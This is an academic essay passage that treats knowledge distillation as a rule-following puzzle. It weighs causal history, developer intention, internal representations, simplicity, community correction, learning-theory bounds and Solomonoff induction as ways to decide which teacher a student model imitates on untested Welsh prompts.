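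One way to choose is to ask what would have changed the transfer set. Removing the prompt would have removed most of the warnings, which is a good reason to count it as part of the teacher. But this test provides no cutoff. Changing the text that T learned from years earlier would also have changed the transfer set, as would changing another model that T was distilled from. Few people would say that the student imitates all of these.

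The data may also come from several models. Suppose T answered 60,000 of the English prompts and another model, U, answered the other 40,000. Koch discusses the philosopher Gareth Evans's theory that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. By analogy, the teacher would be T. But if U answered all the medical questions, U is the dominant source for medicine, and it is unclear why the overall total should decide how the student ought to answer a medical question in Welsh.

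If the developer assigned prompts to the two models at random, the best prediction for the first token $v$ of an answer to a prompt $x$ is the mixture

$$p_{\text{mix}}(v \mid x) = 0.6\,p_T(v \mid x) + 0.4\,p_U(v \mid x).$$

After that, the weights shift toward whichever model was more likely to have written the answer so far. A student that learned this perfectly would imitate a teacher that never ran, even though we know the student's whole history. This weakens the rule that a teacher has to exist.

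### What the developer meant to copy

One could appeal to the intention of the developer, who wanted a copy of T and so regards the 300 flat answers as failures. The skeptic will answer that the developer had thought about only a limited number of cases, none of them in Welsh. If so, the intention is limited in the same way as the transfer set, and "copy T" may always have meant "copy T in English and T\* in Welsh".

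An intention can cover cases that nobody has thought about if it relies on something outside the person's head. Putnam's example is a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech, but whose "elm" still refers to elms because the speaker means whatever experts call elms. A developer who wants the student to give "whatever answer T would give" relies on T in the same way. T has an output for every prompt it can take in, so the intention covers all of those prompts, and anyone with access can find the output by running T. The skeptic can still reinterpret the words "T" and "would give", but that is a doubt about the developer's language, and it would arise even if nobody had trained a student.

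An intention that relies on a principle lacks this support. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles for the behavior of AI systems need interpretation before they settle particular cases. According to *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ambiguity arises both when people write a rule and when a system applies it, and even well-formed rules can be interpreted inconsistently in different contexts. If the developer wanted the student to "be open about its doubts", someone still has to decide whether "probably" is enough of a warning.

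The plan to copy T has two readings, and they conflict even in English. T gives a warning when its own answer is a guess. The student is smaller, so it will sometimes have to guess where T can answer without guessing. A student that copies T's outputs should then answer without a warning, as T did, while a student that copies T's policy should give a warning, because it is guessing. Many developers would want the warning, although the loss rewards leaving it out. A developer who wants the warning but asks for "whatever answer T would give" has described the other behavior, and so has not yet said what would count as an error.

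The developer's intention also doesn't determine where the data came from. Suppose a seller promises answers from a model called V but secretly runs T. The developer intends to copy V, but the student learns from T. Luke is in a similar position, since he means to speak of whoever proved incompleteness but speaks of Peano. The developer can justly complain that the student is a bad copy of V, but the student still learned from T.

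A private intention also has limits as a standard. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a speaker in Toronto who can't use "boot" to mean the luggage space of a car, because no listener there could be expected to understand it. Similarly, a developer who sells the student as "a smaller T" can't answer complaints about Welsh by saying they privately had T\* in mind.

### What the student shares with its teacher inside

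If the student worked inside as T does, this might connect it to T more closely than its outputs could. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study what matching outputs imply about the inside of a model. In their setting, a model turns each context $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, a list of $M$ numbers, and has another vector $g(y)$ for each token $y$. The probability of a token depends on how well the two line up:

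$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)} .$$

Suppose a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$, gives exactly the same probabilities for every token on every input. Then, by a known theorem that Nielsen and colleagues restate, its context vectors are the same as the first model's up to an invertible linear map, so one matrix $A$ gives $f(x) = A f'(x)$ for all $x$. A corresponding matrix connects the token vectors, once each is measured from a fixed reference token. The map can turn or stretch the whole arrangement of vectors but can't bend it. The theorem requires the first model's context vectors and token vectors, measured from fixed reference points, to span all $M$ dimensions. Language models can easily meet this diversity condition because they have many more tokens than dimensions.

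So a perfect copy of T's behavior would also have T's representations, at least in the last step before the output, though it might compute them differently. But we can't apply this theorem to a real student. If the student's vectors have fewer dimensions than T's and T meets the diversity condition, the student can't match T exactly on every input, because T's probabilities vary in more independent directions than the student can reproduce.

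Matching in English alone doesn't help either. Applied only to English contexts, the theorem connects the token vectors and the English context vectors but doesn't constrain the Welsh ones, because it treats $f$ as an arbitrary function. Even T and T\* could be related in this way.

Nielsen and colleagues' main result is that a near match guarantees much less. For any gap $\epsilon$, however small, there are two models whose average KL divergence is below $\epsilon$ but whose context vectors are far from any linear map of each other. In a simple picture of their construction, six tokens sit evenly around a circle, and each context vector points straight at the token that should come next. The second model swaps two neighboring tokens, along with the context vectors that point at them. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because the swap changes which tokens lie opposite those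 two.

At first, the models differ in which tokens they give the second-highest probability. If every context vector has length 1 and every token vector has length $\rho$, the nearest neighbor of the most likely token on the circle gets $e^{-\rho/2}$ times that token's probability. At $\rho = 40$ this factor is about two in a billion. Both models then give nearly all the probability to the same token, so the divergence almost vanishes, although the arrangements are as different as before.

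A corollary applies to distillation on text. If each input in a dataset has only one label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss and still have very different representations. The researchers found a similar pattern among networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Some performed similarly well but had substantially different representations.

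They also define a stricter distance between models, based on log probabilities, that is sensitive to differences between very unlikely tokens, which KL divergence almost ignores. If two models are close by this distance, their representations must be similar. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. A developer with access to T's probabilities could therefore get better evidence of internal similarity than the usual loss provides.

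Such evidence would help explain the student's behavior and might help predict it, but it would not identify which teacher the student imitates. Someone could have made T\* by giving T a little extra training in Welsh, and then a student that shared T's internal structure would also share nearly all of T\*'s.

### The simplest rule that fits

Perhaps the student imitates whichever teacher follows the simplest or most natural rule. Lewis said something like this about Jones and addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more modest version by James Shaw, who thinks Jones means addition because it is the most regular and uniform continuation of the answers that are clearly good. Shaw uses "regular" and "uniform" in their ordinary senses and doesn't rely on Lewis's ranking of properties. On the transfer set, this view favors "warn about guesses in every language", T's rule.

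Simplicity would favor the same rule if the outputs came from T\*, because the English data would be identical. The student would then count as imitating a teacher that had never existed, while its real teacher did something else. This is odd enough to show that being the simplest rule that fits the data doesn't make a rule the one the student is imitating. A defender could accept this and say that simplicity decides which rule the student follows, wherever it got the rule. The encyclopedia also reports an objection that Lewis's account makes it a mystery how people know what they mean without comparing hypotheses. The objection has little force here, since nobody expects the student to know which teacher it imitates.

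Simplicity becomes more useful when we also apply it to the student's Welsh answers, because it can then separate errors from exceptions. Suppose we describe the student's 1,000 Welsh answers by a rule plus a list of the cases that break it. Naming one question out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so listing 200 flat answers about medicine takes about 2,000 bits. Adding "except in Welsh medicine" to the rule takes only 192 bits at 8 bits per character, so the shorter description treats those answers as an exception. If the student had left out only three warnings, listing them would take about 30 bits, and the shorter description would treat them as errors.

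This gives a principled way to tell a slip from a different rule, which the student's behavior alone couldn't provide. But the length of the exception depends on the vocabulary used to state it, as it did with "hedged" and "wedged".

### Testers and users as a community

In his own answer, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke stops looking for a fact about Jones and asks when other people are entitled to say that she means plus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are entitled to say so when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Kripke added that her mistakes shouldn't be bizarre. The practice of saying what others mean is useful because people have to rely on one another. A customer who hands a grocer a note saying "five red apples" needs to know that the grocer will count and sort as the customer would.

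On this view, correctness depends on other people. Suppose a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth confidently calls a blue object "green". Nothing separates what seems right to him from what is right. In a community, other speakers can disagree with him, so he can be wrong. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can produce sequences that fit addition without following the rule, because following it requires a practice in which others evaluate and correct the results. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) similarly argues that a rule gets its force from training, use and correction.

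The student's community would be the people who test it and use it. If a user complains that the student stated a wrong dose as fact, and the testers record this as a defect, then the statement was an error. Neither the user nor the testers need to have heard of T. If the developer's testers also run T on the same prompt and compare the answers, they add a second standard, and the student can then meet one standard and fail the other.

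Barman and colleagues point out that other speakers go on correcting Jones, whereas a model under evaluation is scored against a benchmark, a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases. They add that a community's practice can settle which answer is correct without explaining what ability produces it. The first point is right about one frozen student, but developers collect complaints and train new versions, so the practice does hold the developer, rather than the student, to the rule.

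Simon Blackburn objects that the finitude problem affects Jones's community as much as Jones, because everyone in it can take in numbers only up to some limit. He adds that whatever seems right to the whole community is right, so the community is no better off than Crusoe. The testers' judgments about 1,000 Welsh answers likewise fit many standards that differ on the next answer.

Kripke could reply that he never offered agreement as a fact that fixes the meaning of "+", only as the basis on which people make claims about each other. George Wilson develops this reply, holding that what people mean is settled only over time. That is plausible for warnings, since until someone has used the student in Breton, for example, there may be no settled view of what it should do there.

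It also matters who belongs to the community. English testers and Welsh users may want different amounts of hedging, because speakers' habits differ between languages. People who play the Welsh quiz game want none. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker would not require a community, since they hold that one person's regular behavior over time can be a practice. But if the student's own regular behavior were the standard, the student would again be unable to make a systematic mistake.

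### Three questions for each candidate

| Candidate | Whose outputs did the student learn from? | What will it do in Welsh? | What would be an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's dispositions | No answer, since T and T\* lead to the same student | Full answer | No answer |
| Causal history | T, though the history may not separate T from T with its settings | No answer | Any departure from T, if the source is the standard |
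| The developer's intention | No answer, since the developer can be wrong about the source | No answer | Whatever the developer was trying to avoid |
| Internal structure | No answer | Some help with prediction | No answer |
| The simplest rule | No answer | A guess | Rare departures from the rule, given a vocabulary |
| Testers and users | No answer | No answer | What they would correct, which may vary between groups |

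One response to the table is that nothing is left to find out once we know where the transfer set came from, what the student does with every prompt and what its users want. On this view, the question of which teacher the student really imitates has no further answer, because nothing else about the world depends on it.

Some philosophers argue that the corresponding view about people, that nothing makes it true that someone follows one rule and not another, is incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two versions of the argument. The first is that if all claims that someone follows a rule are false but some are useful, there must be rules about when to make the useful ones, yet the view denies that anyone follows rules. The second is that if such claims have a purpose other than stating facts, some fact has to settle what that purpose is.

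The view about the student avoids this charge because it is narrower. It assumes that developers, testers and users mean something by their words, and denies only that the student's weights contain an additional fact about which teacher the student imitates. Boghossian has observed that Kripke's arguments apply to anything that has content, mind or not, so anyone who uses them here has to explain why they don't also work against Jones. The explanation could be that we already had reason to believe that Jones means something by "+". We had no comparable reason to believe that a student has a teacher in mind.

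Someone who thinks causal history settles what a student imitates will say that the table makes the question look more open than it is. "Imitates" is like "is a copy of", and we decide what something is a copy of by asking what it was made from. The student learned from T, so it imitates T, and its flat answers in Welsh are flaws in the copy. A flaw in this sense can be an improvement, because a student that is more accurate than its teacher is still an unfaithful copy. This account is simple, and it explains why nobody in practice would say that the student perfectly imitates an imaginary model.

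I would accept that the training history determines which teacher a student imitates when one model, run with known settings, produced all the outputs and the developer wanted those outputs copied. People who think there is no further fact can accept this too, as an account of how we use the word "imitate". The two views differ when the teacher ran with a system prompt, when two models each produced some of the outputs, or when the student has to guess at something the teacher knew. In those cases, two people who know every detail of the history could still disagree about whether a flat answer is a bad copy.

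## What learning theory proves about inputs outside the training data

A developer may want to know whether a student's English training will carry over to Welsh before anyone runs it in Welsh. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from samples, has theorems on when a rule that fits a sample will also fit new cases. Its main guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the sample. Theorems that cover cases from other sources assume something about which rules the learner considers or prefers, and that assumption can't come from the transfer set.

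### New prompts from the same source

*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) sets out the framework for yes-or-no questions. A learner has a class $H$ of hypotheses, which are rules that label every input. Each input is drawn independently from the same unknown probability distribution. The learner sees $m$ labeled examples and picks a rule from $H$. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels the next input from that distribution. The guarantee has two parameters, the tolerated error $\varepsilon$ and the probability $\delta$ that an unlucky sample misleads the learner.

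For the student, the label can be whether T's answer to a prompt contains a warning, and each hypothesis is then the pattern of warnings of one possible teacher. Suppose that $H$ is finite and contains the true pattern, which Sterkenburg calls a very strong assumption. Then

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples are enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in $H$ that fits them all has an error of at most $\varepsilon$.

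The proof starts with a single rule whose error exceeds $\varepsilon$. Such a rule fits one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and fits all $m$ with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all $m$ examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This bound falls to $\delta$ when $m$ reaches the number in the formula. With $2^{20}$ rules (about a million) and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both set to 0.01, the formula gives 1,847 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 69.

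The class is much larger for a language model. A student with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so the formula requires about 1.1 trillion examples. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the theory seems unable to explain why large neural networks generalize. A developer can avoid this difficulty by testing the finished student, which is a single rule, so $\ln|H|$ is 0. If its warnings match T's on 461 fresh English prompts, the same margins hold.

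But the guarantee doesn't cover Welsh prompts. "Error" here means a probability under the source, which never produces a Welsh prompt, so T\* has an error of exactly zero as a copy of T.

The guarantee extends to Welsh if the source produces a little of it. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a version for users whose prompts differ from the training prompts. Let $\rho$ be the smallest ratio of an event's probability in training to its probability in use, among all events with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ in use. Any rule with an error of at least $\varepsilon$ in use has an error of at least $\varepsilon\rho$ in training, so the developer needs about $1/\rho$ times as many examples.

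Suppose one training prompt in a thousand is Welsh, half of the users' prompts are Welsh, and the questions are otherwise alike. Then $\rho = 0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, and the sufficient number of examples rises from 1,847 to about 923,000. If no training prompt is Welsh, $\rho$ is 0 and no number of examples is enough.

### Averaging over every possible teacher

Perhaps a clever enough algorithm could do without assumptions. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, count against this. Take three Welsh prompts to which the teacher's answers would be guesses. The teacher could warn (W) or state the guess flatly (F) on each, so there are eight possible completions:

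| Teacher's three answers | Errors of a student that always warns | Errors of a student that never warns | Errors of a student that warns only on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| W W W | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| W W F | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| W F W | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| F W W | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| W F F | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| F W F | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| F F W | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| F F F | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Whatever a student does on a given prompt, the teacher does the same in four rows and the opposite in the other four. So every learner is wrong half the time on average over the eight rows, however it uses the English data.

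Feedback after each prediction doesn't help either. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) describe someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty and then finds out. Over three mornings there are 128 possible strategies, including those that base predictions on earlier results. Each strategy is right every time in exactly one of the eight possible histories, wrong every time in exactly one, and wrong half the time on average across all eight.

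*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the counting argument also applies to evidence from other students. Suppose a developer has distilled 50 students, and all 50 carried their warnings over into Welsh. The 51st student carries its warnings over in exactly half of the logically possible ways for the series to continue. The 50 cases are good evidence about the 51st only for someone who already assumes that students resemble one another, which is sensible but doesn't come from the 50 cases.

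These averages weight every completion equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this weighting describes a world in which learning is impossible, because the next label remains a coin toss after any number of examples. All learners naturally do equally badly in such a world. Wolpert asked anyone who defends a particular algorithm to show that the real world is different. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert needed to justify the equal weights and never did.

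They keep a weaker result that doesn't need the weights. Any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. A student that keeps giving its warnings in Welsh does well if the teacher was T and badly if it was T\*, and a student that drops them does the reverse.

### Goodman's riddle or Hume's

Researchers in machine learning usually trace these theorems to Hume. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that they restate Goodman's riddle instead. The proof pairs every concept $C$ with a second one:

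$$C'(x) = \begin{cases} C(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the training data},\\ 1 - C(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$C'$ is constructed like grue: it agrees with $C$ on the training data and disagrees with it on every new case. Whatever a learner gets right on new cases when the truth is $C$, it therefore gets wrong when the truth is $C'$, and the gains and losses cancel. Lauc adds that the no-free-lunch theorems imply that data are compatible with every lesson, which was Goodman's complaint, and not that data teach us nothing, as Hume's doubt might suggest.

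Lauc then restates the riddle as a theorem of the same kind. Any strategy for extending patterns has an accuracy of one half on unseen cases, averaged over all the languages in which someone might describe the data. The theorem requires the set of languages to be unrestricted, or at least closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the inputs never leads outside the set. Very few sets meet that condition, so the theorem no longer holds under nearly any restriction on the languages. Goodman's preference for entrenched predicates would be one such restriction. Lauc's *Machine Learning and the Philosophical Problems of Induction* (2020) returns to the topic and also connects Goodman's and Quine's doubts about similarity to learning without labels.

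Lauc is right that the rival concepts in the proof are Goodman's, but there is a case that the skeptical conclusion people draw from it is closer to Hume's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the theorems show it to be logically possible for any given learner to fail. This is the first half of Hume's argument, that nobody can prove by logic alone that induction will work. They also read Goodman's riddle as a problem about describing induction, because it concerns which of many patterns a person should extend. The theorems don't address that problem, since they cover every way of extending patterns, sensible or not.

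$C'$ is also a weaker rival than T\*. It reverses the label on new English prompts too, so testing a few of them would expose $C'$ but not T\*. The theorem averages over both without distinguishing them, although only T\* should worry a developer who can easily collect more English data.

### Justification relative to a class of rules

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a procedure fed only with data must have a bias. They deny that standard algorithms are therefore unjustified, because many of these algorithms take two inputs, the data and a class of rules that the user chooses. An example is empirical risk minimization, which picks the rule in the class with the fewest errors on the sample. With $n$ examples, its expected error on new inputs exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

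$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|}{2n}}.$$

For a class of $2^{20}$ rules and 100,000 examples, the formula gives less than one percentage point. It holds for any source, even if the class doesn't contain the true rule. The opposite algorithm, which picks the rule with the most errors on the sample, ends up with a rule close to the worst in the class. So, given the class, picking the rule with the fewest errors is better. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch average because, when there are many inputs, nearly all the labelings in that average are ones no rule in a small class fits much better than guessing.

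The user of a learning algorithm still has to justify the hypothesis class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this takes another inductive argument with its own assumptions, and that justifying those soon leads out of machine learning and into the general problem of induction. They see this as an improvement on the skeptical reading, because an assumption about a specific problem is easier to examine than the general assumption that nature is uniform.

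An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows how little the size of a class settles. Someone wants to learn a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, and sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Two candidates, calculated modulo 19, are

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9.$$

Both functions fit the training data, but $f_1$ sends 0 to 0 and $f_2$ sends 0 to 9. Smaller classes come with better guarantees, but this doesn't favor either function, because they belong to classes of the same size. The class of straight lines $a_1x + a_0$, which contains $f_1$, has $19^2 = 361$ members, as does the class $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, which contains $f_2$.

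In distillation, the student has no explicit list of rules to choose from, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that for deep networks the line between the algorithm and its class of rules is contentious. The bound also compares rules only on inputs from the source. But a class can help with Welsh if every rule in it treats Welsh prompts exactly like English ones, because rules that agree in English then also agree in Welsh.

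### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues build a theorem on this idea. They begin with a network that learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. A rule that picks out cats therefore fits the data as well as a rule that picks out cats when that pixel is red and dogs when it isn't, and a network can represent the second rule almost as easily as the first. Nobody expects a real network to call cats dogs when the pixel is yellow, but the same-source guarantee doesn't rule it out.

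They treat grue in the same way. Each object has two features: $t$, the time at which someone examines it, and $e$, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The task is to output 1 for green and 0 for blue. If $\tau$ is the time at which grue changes over, the two hypotheses are

$$f_{\text{green}}(t,e) = e, \qquad f_{\text{grue}}(t,e) = \begin{cases} e & \text{if } t < \tau,\\ 1-e & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

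All the examples come from before $\tau$, so the green rule and the grue rule both fit them. The green rule uses one feature and the grue rule uses two. Aaronson and colleagues call a rule *k-sparse* if it uses at most $k$ of the $n$ available features, and they interpret Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses, as a preference for small $k$.

The theorem says how many examples a learner restricted to $k$-sparse rules needs when the truth is also $k$-sparse:

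$$m = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The number $d$ bounds the VC dimension of the rules on any $k$ features, where the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The term $k \log n$ accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter, and it only doubles when the number of features goes from a thousand to a million.

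With that many examples, every $k$-sparse rule that fits them very probably has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the training source. The same bound then holds on any other source where the relevant features have the same distribution, even if the two sources differ completely in everything else. The relevant features are those used by the learned rule $h$ or the truth $f$, so there are at most $2k$ of them. Whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on these features, so they disagree equally often on both sources.

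A rule that fits the training data can fail in use even if the features that determine the correct label keep the same distribution. Suppose the correct label is the value of a binary feature $x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$ is 0 throughout training. The rule "$x_1$, reversed when $x_2$ is 1" then fits every training example. If $x_2$ is always 1 in use, the rule is always wrong, even if the distribution of $x_1$ hasn't changed.

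So the theorem doesn't show that a learner will find the green rule. The decision to allow only one feature is what excludes grue. If the learner may use two, grue is still a candidate, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it after $\tau$ because the distribution of times has changed.

### T and T\* as rules about features

Let each prompt have two features, "guess" (1 if T's answer would be a guess) and "Welsh" (1 if the prompt is in Welsh). T warns if "guess" is 1, and T\* warns if "guess" is 1 and "Welsh" is 0. In the transfer set "Welsh" is always 0, so both rules fit. A learner limited to one feature can't choose T\*. If it chooses the "guess" rule, then by the theorem its warnings will carry over to Welsh as long as guesses are as common there as in English.

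T probably guesses more often on Welsh prompts than on English ones, since it was probably trained on less Welsh text. A version of the theorem for approximate matches covers this case. If T guesses on 10% of English prompts and 30% of Welsh ones, the ratio is one third, and the learner needs roughly three times as many examples.

This is the result the developer wanted, but it assumes that the teacher's rule ignores language. If the teacher had been T\*, the correct rule would depend on the feature "Welsh", whose distribution differs between the transfer set and Wales, and the theorem would give no guarantee. A learner limited to one feature would still have chosen T's rule and been wrong on every Welsh guess.

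The result also depends on the choice of features. Replace the two above with "guess outside Welsh" and "guess in Welsh". The counts then reverse:

| Features | T warns if | T\* warns if |
|---|---|---|
| "guess" and "Welsh" | "guess" is 1 | "guess" is 1 and "Welsh" is 0 |
| "guess outside Welsh" and "guess in Welsh" | either feature is 1 | "guess outside Welsh" is 1 |

With the second pair of features, T\* uses one feature and T uses two. A learner limited to one feature now picks T\*'s rule, and if T\* was the teacher, the theorem guarantees that the rule carries over to Welsh. Goodman made the same kind of change in vocabulary to defend grue against the appeal to simplicity. The second pair is also plausible, since a network could well have separate internal detectors for doubt in separate languages.

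Aaronson and colleagues accept that Goodman's point applies to them, since the reversed rule for cats and dogs would be the natural one if the hypotheses were written in a suitable way. They answer by assuming that we always experience the world through distinguished features, such as sight and hearing. That may be fair for animals with eyes and ears, but a language model's input is a sequence of tokens, and no token marks a prompt as Welsh or as likely to lead to a guess. A rule that detected likely guesses from a few English words would be sparse, but most Welsh prompts would not contain those words, so the match would fail. A network can use "guess" as a feature only if it has already formed that feature, which happens in training before distillation.

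They also prove a version that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The first layer of a network typically mixes its inputs, so that a rule that used one feature before the mixing appears to use many after it. They therefore count directions instead of features. A rule is a *k-subspace junta* if it has the form

$$f(x) = g(Wx),$$

where $W$ is a matrix with $k$ rows that turns the $n$ features into $k$ weighted sums, and $g$ is any function of those sums. Rotating the axes changes $W$ but not $k$. The condition for carrying over is now that the two sources match in all the directions that the truth and the learned rule use.

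If $g$ can be any function, the class can fit anything, and the guarantee is lost. Even a single choice of $g$ can give the class infinite VC dimension. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of rules that output 1 if the whole-number part of a weighted sum is odd. With a reasonable limit on $g$, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $n$ rather than to its logarithm.

The new count doesn't help choose between T and T\*, because each rule uses one direction, or weighted sum of features, in both vocabularies. With the first pair of features, T uses "guess" alone, which counts as a weighted sum, and T\* warns exactly when "guess" minus "Welsh" equals 1. With the second pair, T uses the sum of the two features and T\* uses the first alone. The count therefore no longer depends on the vocabulary, but it no longer favors T either.

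Grue does worse than T\* here because it reverses the labels of both emeralds and sapphires at once, and no single cutoff along one direction can reproduce that. This holds only when $e$ is the feature. If we replaced $e$ with a feature that equals $e$ before $\tau$ and $1-e$ afterwards, the grue rule would use one direction, and no single cutoff would give the green rule. A rotation can't turn $e$ into that feature, so the basis-independent version removes the need to choose an orientation for the axes, but we must still choose which quantities to start from.

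### Weighting hypotheses by program length

Universal induction tries to do without a list of features by considering every hypothesis that a computer could work out. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. Each computer program that produces data counts as a hypothesis, and its starting weight halves with every additional bit of length. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the resulting weight of an observed string of bits $b$ as

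$$\lambda_U(b) = \sum_{\rho \in D_{U,b}} 2^{-|\rho|}.$$

$U$ is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. $D_{U,b}$ is the set of minimal programs that make $U$ print something beginning with $b$, and $|\rho|$ is the length of program $\rho$ in bits. To predict the next bit, the learner compares the weight of $b$ followed by 1 with the weight of $b$ followed by 0.

Suppose that the exception for Welsh makes T\*'s program 20 bits longer than T's. T then starts with $2^{20}$ times the weight of T\*. The English examples never change that ratio, so a learner that considered only these two would expect warnings in Welsh at odds of about a million to one.

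The theory also limits a learner's total loss. The loss on each observation is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability the learner gave to what happened. On any sequence, the learner's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis it considers by at most the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that hypothesis's starting weight. If the teacher was T\*, the learner loses about 20 bits on the first flat Welsh guess, drops T, and predicts well from then on. This requires the learner to see the correct answer after each prediction. A student frozen after English training sees no corrections and would lose about 20 bits again on every Welsh guess.

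Ebtekar and colleagues make the strongest recent case for universal induction. If neither data nor experience with earlier learning problems can supply a bias, learning has to start with one. They concede that what counts as simple depends on the description language, so much so that any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity. They therefore ask which predictors are accessible to a given observer. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can obtain it with one short command, and a reader who knows the play needs only its title. An *information vantage point* is a universal machine that can consult everything the observer already has, and program length is measured on that machine. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than universal induction from this vantage point only if its code contains information about the data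 that the vantage point lacks. Nobody can create such information by writing a short program. They conclude that no realistic alternative will predict much better, though universal induction may still predict wrongly.

This comes close to Goodman's entrenchment. An observer with access to what people have written can refer to hedging in a few bits but has to define "wedged". The length of the shortest reference gives the measure that critics of entrenchment had asked for. But T\* can be stated without the word "wedged" by adding "except in Welsh", which is also short.

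The choice of machine is the approach's best-known weakness. Neth describes "natural" machines, on which a string of zeros is simplest if it continues with zeros, and "gruesome" ones, on which it is simplest if it switches to ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that two machines can assign the same sequence probabilities that differ by any ratio. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any way of acting, in any environment, is optimal on some universal machine.

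Ebtekar and colleagues answer that people could agree on one reference machine and store their preferred languages where it can look them up. Using one of those languages then requires only a short pointer. This removes much of the disagreement between human observers, who share most of their languages, but it gives a gruesome community no reason to change. They also coin a grue-like word, "saferous", which means safe as long as some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E holds throughout an AI system's training and fails once people use the system, training on safe responses is equally training on saferous ones. They leave a full treatment of such cases to later work.

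Another reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate, because the predictions of different machines converge. Neth points out that this convergence holds for the ideal method, which no computer can run, but not always for computable approximations to it. Convergence also wouldn't settle the Welsh case, because two machines can come to agree about a long stream of English prompts, and agree that a Welsh prompt is very unlikely, while disagreeing completely about the answer to it.

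No computable method can replace the ideal. Putnam gave the argument in 1963, and Sterkenburg states it briefly. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence, but the sequence is computable, so some other program predicts it perfectly.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs contributes to the theory's guarantee. The method eventually learns any computable pattern because it gives every computable hypothesis some positive weight, and any other positive weights would give the same guarantee. In the case of the two teachers, the proof shows that a learner that gives T\* any positive weight will recover once it sees Welsh answers from T\*. Before then, T leads because of program length, and that lead depends on the machine.

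Ebtekar and colleagues suggest counting a student's pretraining text, or the resulting weights, as part of the vantage point. How much the exception for Welsh adds to the length of a program would then depend on what the student learned before distillation. They regard the evidence that real networks favor short programs as preliminary.

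## How earlier training decides between equally well-supported generalizations

Researchers can test a consequence of Ebtekar and colleagues' suggestion. If a model's earlier training affects which continuations are easy for it, models with different earlier training should behave differently on new inputs even after identical further training. Most of the tests involve *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and *fine-tuning*, a shorter later stage on chosen examples. Distilling a pretrained student is a kind of fine-tuning, so these tests are relevant to the choice between T and T\*.

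### Equal test scores, different behavior

In machine learning the problem goes by the name "underspecification", which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, applied to complete training procedures. For a trained predictor $f$, let

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

be its average loss on new examples from the training source $P$. A procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors with nearly the same $R_P(f)$. They examined working systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In each case they changed a choice that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and other random choices. The resulting predictors did equally well on new examples from the training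 source. They differed on stress tests, which probe one particular behavior with specially designed inputs.

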